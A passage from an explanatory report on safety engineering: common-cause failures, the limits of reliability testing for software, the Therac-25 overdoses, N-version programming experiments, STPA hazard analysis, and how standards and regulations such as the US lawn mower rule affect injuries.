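| Two channels, all failures independent | 0.000026 | SIL 4 |
| Two channels, a tenth of failures shared | 0.00046 | SIL 3 |

The second channel makes the function about 10 times as dependable. The improvement would be 170 times if the two channels failed independently, but common causes account for 95 percent of the remaining risk.

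Adding channels helps little when they share some failures. Lundteigen calculates that four channels with the same failure rate and yearly tests would have a PFD of about one in a billion if they were independent. If only 5 percent of failures are shared, the PFD is 0.00022, hardly better than the 0.00024 for two channels. The 0.00022 is somewhat pessimistic because the model assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel. A method from the Norwegian oil industry multiplies the shared part by 0.3 for four channels, which would lower the PFD to about 0.00007, still tens of thousands of times higher than for independent channels.

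Repairs can also cancel the benefit of redundancy. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a redundant pair of channels where the operator disconnects both for a month whenever one needs repair, while the plant keeps running. This adds 0.0015 to the probability of failure on demand, nearly 60 times the contribution from hidden independent failures.

The value of β therefore largely determines the result, yet engineers know it less well than almost anything else in the calculation. Common-cause failures are rare, so the published values, typically between 1 and 10 percent, rest partly on expert judgment. For machinery, engineers can use a checklist that gives points for measures such as separate cables, different technologies and trained designers. A score of 35 or less gives a β of 10 percent, and a score above 85 gives 1 percent. The checklist is a sensible guide to better design, but it does not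 measure β.

Failure rates are uncertain too. Lundteigen compares two sources for pressure transmitters, a common type of sensor. One manufacturer reports 32 to 41 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours for its product, while a handbook based on experience at oil and gas plants lists 2,000 for an average transmitter. With yearly tests, the manufacturer's figure would put the sensor in the SIL 3 band, and the handbook's would put it near the worse end of SIL 2. Manufacturers often leave out failures caused by installation and use, and hear little from customers after the guarantee expires. Lundteigen therefore prefers the handbook for predicting failure rates in a plant.

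### What a test without failures can prove

Engineers can test the whole function instead of adding up the failure rates of its parts. If its probability of failure on each trial is p, the probability that it passes n independent trials is (1-p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. If the function passes all n trials, engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that it fails on fewer than 3/n of demands. The limits given earlier for the 565 trials of the Sig Sauer pistol and the 32 nuclear weapon accidents come from the same rule.

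Testers need 30 trials without a failure to show that a function is good enough for the SIL 1 band, 300 for SIL 2, 3,000 for SIL 3 and 30,000 for SIL 4. A single failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the failure probability from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need over 50% more trials to show the same reliability.

For a function that works continuously, the calculation uses hours instead of trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of hours without a failure. This is practical for many kinds of hardware because engineers can combine the records of many copies. In an example by Lundteigen, 35 valves were in use for three years, about 920,000 hours in total, and had one hidden dangerous failure. The best estimate is therefore 1.1 failures per million hours, with an upper limit of about 5.

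Some requirements are far too strict to verify by this method. Certification rules for airliners called for less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Even a thousand computers running in parallel would need 340 years. The requirement is not excessive. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that it implies a probability of about 10 percent of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

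The rule of three applies to any device or program, including an AI agent, provided that the trials are independent, the probability of failure stays the same, and the testers notice every failure. If they change the design, they cannot simply count the earlier trials as evidence for the new version.

Above all, the trials must resemble real use. If engineers test a saw brake 3,000 times with a moist probe, the results don't show how it responds to very dry fingertips, however small the calculated limit. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system's reliability varies greatly between sites because its users do different things with it. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

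### The 1993 arguments about software

Software can have a failure rate even though a program contains a given fault from the beginning or not at all, because the inputs that make a faulty program fail arrive from its surroundings at unpredictable times. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, explained this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993).

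Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control program with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the program would fail about once in ten billion hours, so testers with one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. Butler and Finelli added that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

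Testers normally correct the faults they find, so the program should improve during testing. Butler and Finelli examined whether this would save enough time, using data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the experimenters removed six faults. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and calculated that 23 faults would have to be removed before the program was reliable enough. Finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The estimates for the six programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even with the generous assumption that the trend continued.

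Littlewood and Strigini, who worked independently of them, explained why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early. Those that remain are harder to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In a command and control system they studied, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cited data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A correction can also introduce a new fault, and they thought only another long period without failures could give confidence that it had not.

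Redundancy seems to offer a way around the problem. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input. If the versions fail independently, the system fails on about three inputs in a trillion. At one input per second, that is a failure probability of about one in a hundred million per hour, and showing this would not require thousands of years of testing.

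But the calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, which testers cannot establish. Butler and Finelli described versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions should fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true figure were once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. To rule out the higher rate, they would have to measure joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing a single highly reliable program. Experiments with separately written programs had already found many more joint failures than would be expected if failures were independent.

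Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking how much a test should change somebody's mind. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a prior belief and revises it in the light of evidence. For a person who starts with essentially no opinion about the failure rate, they calculated that after t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is:

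t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours, this person should give the program an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of running for another million. Someone could believe after such a test that the program will probably run for a million hours only if they had given this nearly even odds before the test, in which case the test would have added almost nothing to their confidence.

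### Replies to the arguments

Few engineers dispute this arithmetic, but it is less discouraging for some programs than for others. Butler and Finelli calculated how testing time depends on how often a program receives an input, assuming that each test takes a tenth of a second and that the permitted failure probability is still one in a billion over ten hours.

| Inputs in real use | Expected testing time until a failure |
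|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

This shortens testing for functions that rarely have to act. If testers can simulate a high level in the tank once a second, they can run the logic unit's program through the 30,000 trials for SIL 4 in under nine hours. Butler and Finelli warned that the table is optimistic, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and someone also has to check the answers. Testing at this rate doesn't save time for a flight-control program, which has to respond at least ten times a second.

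Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that fast, cheap computers had made much longer tests possible. They thought the main doubts were therefore now about the testing equipment. A simulator may not reproduce real conditions, and the program that marks each answer right or wrong may be mistaken. They also rejected the fixed limits others had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the same limit cannot apply to a few lines of code in a nuclear protection system and a vast air traffic control network.

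**Prior evidence.** Engineers usually know something about a new program. They may have built similar ones with the same methods, and they can keep each new version close to one that has worked well. Littlewood and Strigini accepted such evidence but calculated that it counts for less than people assume. If a method has succeeded in all of n projects and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed in the next is (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next still has a one in twelve chance of failing. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the new project is just like the old ones. A good record and a long test together justify more confidence than either alone, but by their estimate that confidence was often still several orders of magnitude short of the requirement.

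A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including those testers would never try. Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991) took this approach in *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform*. They proposed a computer for real-time control that used only techniques they could describe completely in mathematics, and gave up more powerful ones that engineers could assess only by simulation and testing.

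Littlewood and Strigini saw two weaknesses in proofs. A proof can contain a mistake, though they expected better techniques to make this much less likely. More fundamentally, a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. If it sets the tank's safe level too high, a program that provably follows it can still let the tank overflow. In 1993, they did not think proof could yet give practically complete assurance for any real application. By 2011, they found that the tools had improved, but that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

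They had also come to think that proof and careful design support a different kind of claim. Such evidence gives grounds for believing, with some probability of being wrong, that a program has no faults at all, rather than that it fails once in a million hours. This helps when a simple program backs up a complex one. Suppose that tests show the complex program failing on at most one demand in 1,000, and that engineers are 99 percent sure the simple one is perfect. If the complex program's failures are unrelated to whether the simple one is perfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100,000. The 99 percent is still a judgment, but a far more modest claim than a failure rate of one in a billion.

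**Simpler designs.** Proofs and reliability calculations are practical only if engineers design the system with them in mind. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend using few interacting parts and keeping their interactions simple. Littlewood and Strigini favor putting the safety functions in small subsystems, as separate as possible from the rest. They note that designers often do the opposite, because software makes it easy to add features.

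Some engineers would rather not quantify the risk of software failure. The guidance for certifying airliner software took this position, on the grounds that no available method gave trustworthy figures, and relied on good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini summarized its policy as requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification", which some readers called a caricature. The guidance acknowledged what testing could not show, but its critics had a point, because following good practice does not reveal how often the software will fail, and an aircraft's overall risk depends on that. IEC 61508 is not entirely consistent about statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard highly recommends it at SIL 4, while another acknowledges that it can hardly demonstrate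 ultra-high reliability.

The most practical answer is to design the plant so that its safety doesn't rely on such a claim. Littlewood and Strigini reported that British nuclear guidelines did not allow engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000, however good it seemed. By their account, the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor could fail on no more than one demand in ten million. Under the guidelines, a design with that target would need a second channel, independent of the software, that fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. The designer would still have to look for anything the two channels share, such as a sensor, a power supply or a mistaken idea of what counts as dangerous.

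## Why did software need different safety methods?

A program is a set of instructions, so it does not wear out as a valve does. Its failures are all systematic, and every copy has the same faults, so replacing it with another copy or keeping one as a backup does not help. Years of good service are also weaker evidence of a sound design for a program than for a valve, because the program may still fail the first time someone uses it in a new way or on a different machine.

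### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government files.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. To make X-rays, the machine fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a target, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the path of the beam. The main hazard was that the machine could fire the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, with nothing to weaken or spread it.

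The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it from earlier machines. In 1983 the company analyzed the Therac-25's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The company left out programming errors, reasoning that testing had reduced them, and noted that software does not wear out. Without justification, it put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion. Leveson and Turner infer that this figure covered only hardware faults.

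On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing a patient for electron treatment. She typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to "e", and pressed the return key several times to accept the other values. The screen showed that the beam was ready, and she turned it on.

The program took about eight seconds to set some of the machine's magnets. It should have checked for changes throughout, but a coding mistake made it stop checking after the first of several short delays. If the operator changed the mode later in the eight seconds, the screen showed the change and the turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. Leveson and Turner found no sign that the program checked whether the two matched.

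The machine shut down and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet attached to it described this only as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose was either too high or too low. The display showed a large underdose because the radiation had overwhelmed the detectors. The operator was used to harmless interruptions (a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days), so she pressed the single key that resumed treatment. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

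The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the accident. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction, and one reportedly said it could not overdose a patient. The hospital put it back into service. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with her to reproduce the fault, and he had to practice before he could type fast enough to trigger it.

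The Therac-20 had the same fault. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist in Chicago investigated why his Therac-20 kept blowing fuses whenever a new class of students began using it. Some of the students' unusual sequences of edits to the settings triggered the fault, but the machine's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The older machine's good record was therefore evidence about the software and the hardware together. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the whole system and that software safe in one machine may be dangerous in another.

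AECL had also been too confident after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. It blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault, and claimed its modifications had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed strange burns that December, the hospital's staff did not believe the machine could have caused them, partly because of this claim.

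A different software fault caused a second overdose in Yakima in January 1987. AECL then agreed to add a sensor to check the turntable's position and a hardware circuit to shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration wrote that the agency could not be certain that all the software faults were gone, but was confident that the added safety features would prevent another catastrophe. Leveson and Turner similarly concluded that no single software error should be able to cause a catastrophe. The new circuit could shut off the beam without relying on the program, just as a relay can cut off a motor's power.

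### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification and the system takes a majority vote. This depends on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of this assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked alone and could not discuss the project with one another. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more inputs and compared the answers with those of another program that had already undergone several million tests.

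Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from California failed on all 323. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input.

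Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in mathematical knowledge. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form at one of the points. If they do lie on a line, the angle is 180 degrees at the middle point and zero at either end. More than one student forgot one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers.

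Voting still helped. The observed rates below come from Knight and Leveson, and the last row is calculated from the individual programs' failure rates.

| Arrangement | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | 700 |
| Majority of three programs, as observed | 40 |
| Majority of three programs, if failures were independent | about 1 |

Voting made the system about 18 times as reliable, but it would have made it several hundred times as reliable if the failures had been independent. The same thing happens with two valves that share causes of failure, though here the shared cause was the way people think about a problem.

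Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually, that 200 tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diverse designs. They believed a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed less often than any of the UCLA programs with published failure rates. The students had tested their own programs before the 200 tests, which were only a final screen. The specification was short because it let programmers choose their own methods. A later UCLA experiment used a 64-page specification that dictated many of the algorithms, which probably made the programs more alike. The UCLA researchers had found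 few identical faults, but Knight and Leveson replied that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input.

Another critic argued that a vote goes wrong only if the programs agree on the same wrong answer. This argument is partly convincing when a system can switch to a safe state. In a Swedish railway system that used two programs, any disagreement turned the signals red, so two different wrong answers would only have delayed trains. The argument is weaker for an aircraft that needs a correct answer to stay in the air.

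The best support for Knight and Leveson came from a NASA-led group that tested 20 programs from four universities and included one of the UCLA critics, John Kelly. Knight and Leveson say the group's study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. They did not claim that N-version programming never works or that their figures apply to every program. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* still described the correlation between faults as a matter of debate.

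The method's other drawback was its cost, which has fallen. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program because language models write them cheaply. These versions may not fail more independently than the students' programs did, since versions from one model could easily contain the same kinds of mistakes.

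### Prescribing how programmers work

Testing cannot establish very low failure rates for complex software. Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, notes that there is also no agreed way to calculate the failure rate of design errors. Standards such as IEC 61508 therefore prescribe how developers should work, with stricter requirements where a failure would do more harm.

The guidance for airliner software, DO-178C, has five levels, from E for software whose failure has no effect on safety to A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. The required tests become more thorough at each of the upper levels:

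- At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program.
- At level B, they must also make every decision come out both ways.
- At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose a program opens the doors of a train if the train has stopped and is either at a platform or in an emergency. These three conditions have eight possible combinations. Two tests are enough to produce both outcomes, but level A requires at least four, such as the following.

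| Stopped | At a platform | Emergency | Doors open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in whether the train has stopped, so they show that this condition matters. The first and third rows show the same for the platform, and the last two for the emergency.

These tests would detect that a programmer had written "and" instead of "or", but they would not reveal that the rule ignores a passenger caught in the closing doors, because both the program and its specification omit that condition.

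The evidence that such practices reduce failures is thin. Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded software, finds little evidence of how effective the level A test requirement is. Airliners have a good safety record under these rules, but the record does not show which practices are responsible. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) accepted that any argument for a program's dependability will rely partly on how people developed it. But it called for developers to state exactly what they claim about the program and to provide evidence for it, an approach related to the safety case. Rushby's *Sufficient Evidence?* summarized the report's view of process and testing as "necessary but not sufficient".

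A different criticism is that most of this effort addresses the wrong mistakes. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, argues that nearly all standards for safety-critical software focus on whether the program meets its requirements, while almost all software-related accidents come from flaws in the requirements. By this account, the coding error at Tyler was unusual. "Almost all" may be too strong, since the British analysis of 34 control-system incidents attributed 44 percent to inadequate specification. Even so, that was the largest category, and better coding would have prevented few of those incidents.

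### Accidents without a broken part

Some accidents happen even though every part meets its specification. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. Its software had to shut the engines down as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs also produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew about but had not mentioned in the software requirements. The software probably treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 meters above the surface.

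Another example is the 2012 crash of a Tupolev airliner landing in Moscow. Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust to slow a plane on the runway, and an interlock prevented them from deploying until switches detected the plane's weight on its wheels. Because the landing was soft and there was a crosswind, the switches did not respond. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner, which pushed the plane forward into a highway embankment.

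Engineers who count a mistake in the specification as a systematic failure would say that something failed in both cases, so the disagreement is partly about the definition of failure. But it also affects where analysts look for problems. Analysts doing a failure mode and effects analysis of the Tupolev would consider what happens if a switch breaks, and could easily miss a landing in which a working switch gives no signal.

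Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, gives commands based on its information about the system. An accident can happen when a command is wrong for the circumstances, whether because of a broken part, missing information or a bad rule. Her method for finding such commands is system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA.

### An automatic door

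Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, demonstrates STPA on the doors of a train. The analysis starts with the accidents to prevent: someone falls out, a door hits someone, or passengers cannot get out in an emergency. These lead to three hazards:

1. The doors close on a person.
2. The doors open while the train is moving or away from a platform.
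3. People cannot leave during an emergency.

The analyst next draws the control loop. The controller sends commands to a motor that moves the doors, and sensors report the doors' position, whether anyone is in the doorway, and the train's state. The analyst then asks whether it could be dangerous to give each command, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. The answers depend on the circumstances. For the "open" command, they include the following.

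| Circumstances | Opening the doors | Leaving them closed |
|---|---|---|
| The train is moving | Hazardous | Not hazardous if people can walk to another car in an emergency |
| Stopped, emergency | Safe, unless it happens too late | Hazardous |
| Stopped at a platform, no emergency | Safe | Hazardous if the doors are closing on someone |
| Stopped away from a platform, no emergency | Hazardous | Usually safe |

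Each hazardous entry becomes a requirement. For example, the controller must not open the doors while the train is moving. The third row produces the requirement missing from the earlier program, that the controller must reopen the doors if they are closing on someone.

In the second step, the analyst looks for reasons the controller might give a hazardous command. It might close the doors on a passenger because a sensor has broken, but it might also do so with no broken parts, because the signal arrives late or the designer never included a sensor.

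The method can also reveal conflicts between requirements. Suppose the train has stopped short of the platform and the doors are closing on someone's arm. Opening them risks a fall, and leaving them closed injures the arm. Thomas's table of "open" commands counts opening as hazardous here, while his final specification seems to require it. He describes a formal check that flags any case where both acting and not acting are hazardous, but it works only if the analyst has recorded both hazards for that case. The engineers have to resolve any conflict it finds, for example by opening the doors just far enough to free the arm.

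### The case for keeping the older methods

STPA does not give a probability. It can show that a broken doorway sensor would be dangerous, but not whether the railway should test the sensor every month or every year, or whether a second one is worth its cost. Those decisions require failure rates and the kind of calculation engineers use for valves. Thomas accepts that fault trees are powerful for analyzing combinations of failures and failure mode and effects analysis is useful for physical parts. Both methods work best where the parts are well understood and fail in a limited number of ways.

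Leveson and Thomas make much larger claims for STPA, stating that in every comparison it found all the causes that the older methods found and many others, at much lower cost. But they developed and teach the method, and a longer list of possible causes does not necessarily mean fewer accidents. The result also depends on which circumstances the analyst decides to include.

Leveson's objection to probabilities is strongest for software. She argues that anyone who knew enough about a particular fault to estimate its probability could correct it. She also points to the US Navy's submarine safety program, which bases decisions on verifiable observations and tests and does not accept predicted probabilities. The Navy lost a submarine about every three years before the program began in 1963, and by 2017 it had lost none that the program covered. This is good evidence that an organization can manage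 a serious risk without such predictions, but weaker evidence against using them for valves and relays, whose failure rates engineers can measure.

Engineers can combine the two approaches. They can use STPA to identify the dangerous commands and the conditions that lead to them, then use failure rates to estimate how often a broken part would create those conditions.

### When the function itself is inadequate

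Car manufacturers face a similar problem with cameras and other sensors that must interpret the road. Their standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, ISO 26262, covers a camera that stops working, but not a working camera that fails to recognize a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses this second danger under the term "safety of the intended functionality."

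The standard distinguishes a weakness in the function from the circumstances that make it dangerous. For example, an automatic emergency brake might rely on a camera that performs poorly in glare, which becomes dangerous when the sun is low and a pedestrian is in the road. The manufacturer has to look for such combinations, judge the risk and improve the design. It might add radar, which glare does not affect, or restrict where the function operates. The analysis also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car usually brakes by itself.

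An accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 involved both problems. An automated test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The person in the driver's seat, who should have intervened, had been looking at a phone.

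ISO 21448 sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. Engineers can test the known hazardous situations one by one and change the design until the risk is acceptable. They search for unknown hazardous situations with varied simulations and long drives on public roads. This search has the usual limits of statistical testing.

Making the brake more sensitive does not always make the car safer, because braking hard for a shadow on a highway can cause a rear-end collision. The designer must balance missed pedestrians against false alarms, and the right balance depends on the traffic. Under the standard, manufacturers are also expected to keep watching for new hazards after they sell the car. They can correct many of these with a software update, but must then show that the update has not made the car more dangerous in situations it used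 to handle well.

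## Who sets safety standards, and do the standards reduce injuries?

ISO 21448, like most of the standards described so far, is voluntary. Organizations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards but cannot enforce them. A standard gains force when a law refers to it, a customer requires it, or a court uses it to judge whether a product was safe enough.

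### How standards come to bind manufacturers

Committees write most standards. Many members work for manufacturers, and others come from test laboratories, government agencies and sometimes trade unions. The members circulate a draft, consider comments and vote. In this process, consensus means broad agreement after the committee has considered every objection, so the majority can outvote a member who still objects.

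For a machine such as a power press, ISO 12100 covers the whole design. It sets out how to list the hazards, estimate the risks and choose protective measures, starting with safer design. If the designer chooses an interlocked guard that stops the slide when somebody opens it, ISO 13849 covers the parts of the control system that stop the slide. The designer uses it to choose the grade these parts must meet, from "a" to "e", based on how serious the injury would be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Grade "a" allows up to one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, while "e" allows fewer than one in ten million hours.

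IEC 61508 applies beyond machinery. A company that sells programmable safety controllers can design them to this standard, and the press designer can then use such a controller as a component under ISO 13849.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation sets general requirements and gives legal weight to standards that supply the technical details. The European Commission asks European standards organizations to write these standards. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may use a different method but loses this presumption. If the standards organizations refuse the request or miss the deadline, the Commission can write the specifications itself.

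The CE marking is the manufacturer's declaration that a machine meets the EU's requirements. How much outside checking this involves depends on the machine:

- For most machines, the manufacturer does the assessment itself.
- For some more dangerous ones, including hand-fed table saws, the manufacturer may do this only if it follows published standards or specifications that cover all the relevant requirements.
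- For a few, such as tools that drive nails with an explosive cartridge, the manufacturer must always involve an independent organization called a notified body.

The manufacturer must keep its technical file for at least ten years. Authorities can ask to see the source code if they need it to check that the machine is safe.

American law sets safety rules for consumer products one product at a time. Where manufacturers have already adopted a voluntary standard, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can impose a mandatory rule only if it finds that the standard is unlikely to reduce the risk enough, or that too few manufacturers are likely to comply. It must also find that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs and that no less burdensome rule would reduce the risk enough. Manufacturers then certify their own products based on tests. Independent laboratories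 such as UL also test many tools against voluntary standards, and retailers often require a laboratory's mark where the law does not.

Enforcement continues after the sale. A manufacturer in the EU that has reason to think its machine breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and must tell the authorities if the machine is dangerous. In the United States, companies usually agree to recalls without an order. The Cato Institute's *Why Regulate Consumer Product Safety* points out that the threat of litigation may motivate both these agreements and voluntary standards. It adds that the CPSC had not done well in court, which limited how much the agency could demand.

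### Lawn mowers

The US rule for walk-behind mowers, 16 CFR 1205, is a useful test of regulation because the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) published its predictions in advance. On most older mowers, the blade turned whenever the engine was running. The manual's instructions were to stop the engine before clearing wet grass from a jammed discharge chute. According to CPSC's *Power Lawnmowers*, users often left the engine running to avoid restarting it, and many lost fingers.

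Since 30 June 1982, new mowers have needed a hold-to-run control on the handle. The blade must stop within three seconds after the operator lets go, and the operator must use a second control before it can start again. The rule also requires a warning label and shields that keep out a foot-shaped probe.

The CPSC expected users to disable the blade control if they had to pull a starter cord after every release. Its original standard therefore required a powered restart on any mower whose control stopped the whole engine. The agency's *Power Lawn Mowers* describes the later version, which also accepts a pull cord within 24 inches of the top of the handle, or a foot shield all the way around.

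In 1979, CPSC estimated that mower blades injured about 77,000 people a year and caused 9,900 amputations of fingers and toes (*§ 1205.8 Findings*, 2013). It predicted that its mower rule would prevent about 60,000 of these injuries or make them less severe, and would add about 35 dollars to the price of a mower that lasted eight years.

| Requirement | Injuries prevented or reduced per year | Yearly cost | Yearly savings, excluding pain and suffering |
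|---|---|---|---|
| Blade control | 46,500 | $167 million | $165 million |
| Foot shields | 13,000 | $22 million | $46 million |

By these figures, the blade control would roughly pay for itself even if a lost finger caused no pain.

It is harder to say what happened afterwards, because the published estimates count different things.

| Period | Injuries per year | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
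| 1972–73 | 60,500 | Emergency-room cases from power mowers and garden tractors |
| About 1977 | 77,000 | Blade contact only |
| 1986 | 37,000 | Emergency-room cases from mowers |
| 2013–15 | 35,000 | Emergency-room cases from walk-behind mowers |

The difference between 77,000 and 35,000 injuries is not a reliable measure of the rule's effect. The 77,000 probably includes people treated outside emergency rooms, since it is larger than the earlier emergency-room total for all causes. The later figures include injuries that a blade control cannot prevent, such as those from thrown stones, which CPSC's *Lawn Mower Safety* assigns to a separate voluntary standard.

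The last two rows are the easiest to compare. If mowers lasted eight years, about half of those in use in 1986 would have predated the rule, compared with almost none of those in use in 2013. Yet the number of injuries barely fell between those years. The US population grew by about a third, so injuries per person fell by more than a quarter, but part of that drop may be because more households paid someone else to mow the lawn.

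*Labeling and performance standards for product safety* (1996), a study of this rule, provides better evidence. It found that the three-second blade stop reduced injuries, while the warning label had no measurable effect. An engineer would expect this from the order of protective measures, since the blade stops whether or not the user has read the label.

Research on the CPSC's work as a whole is less consistent. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* found no clear evidence of a significant benefit in either national accident data or hospital data on particular products. *Does the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission make a difference?* used each state's accidental home death rates from 1961 to 1982 to estimate that the agency had prevented 17,941 deaths. The death rate was already falling before the agency existed, so any estimate depends heavily on how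 much further it would have fallen without the agency. The effect of a well-defined safety function on one product is easier to evaluate.

### Nail guns

Sequential triggers on nail guns roughly halve the injury rate, and manufacturers have been able to build them for more than 40 years. But in 2015 the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organization that approves standards written by others, accepted a revised nail-gun standard that still did not require them for all construction work.

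In *The New ANSI Nail Gun Standard is a Lost Opportunity for Safety*, three senior NIOSH officials (Howard, Branche and Earnest, 2016) blamed the way the standard was made. A trade association used the canvass method, in which the developer commonly writes the first draft and then polls the members by letter. This saves travel costs but leaves little room for discussion. Of the 44 members, one represented labor and none represented consumers, yet nail guns sent about 14,000 workers and 11,000 consumers to emergency rooms each year between 2006 and 2011.

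Manufacturers have argued that contact triggers suit fast, repetitive jobs such as roofing, and that trained workers can use them safely. The 2002 edition of the standard had already called on manufacturers to ship large framing nailers with a sequential trigger, though users could still fit a contact trigger.

The argument from training has some support, since trained apprentices in the survey of carpenters had fewer injuries. But consumers, who made up 44 percent of the injured, seldom receive any training, so it does not help most of them. The membership figures show that the people most likely to be shot had almost no say in how much risk to accept for the extra speed, though this does not prove that the committee reached the wrong answer.

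### Table saws

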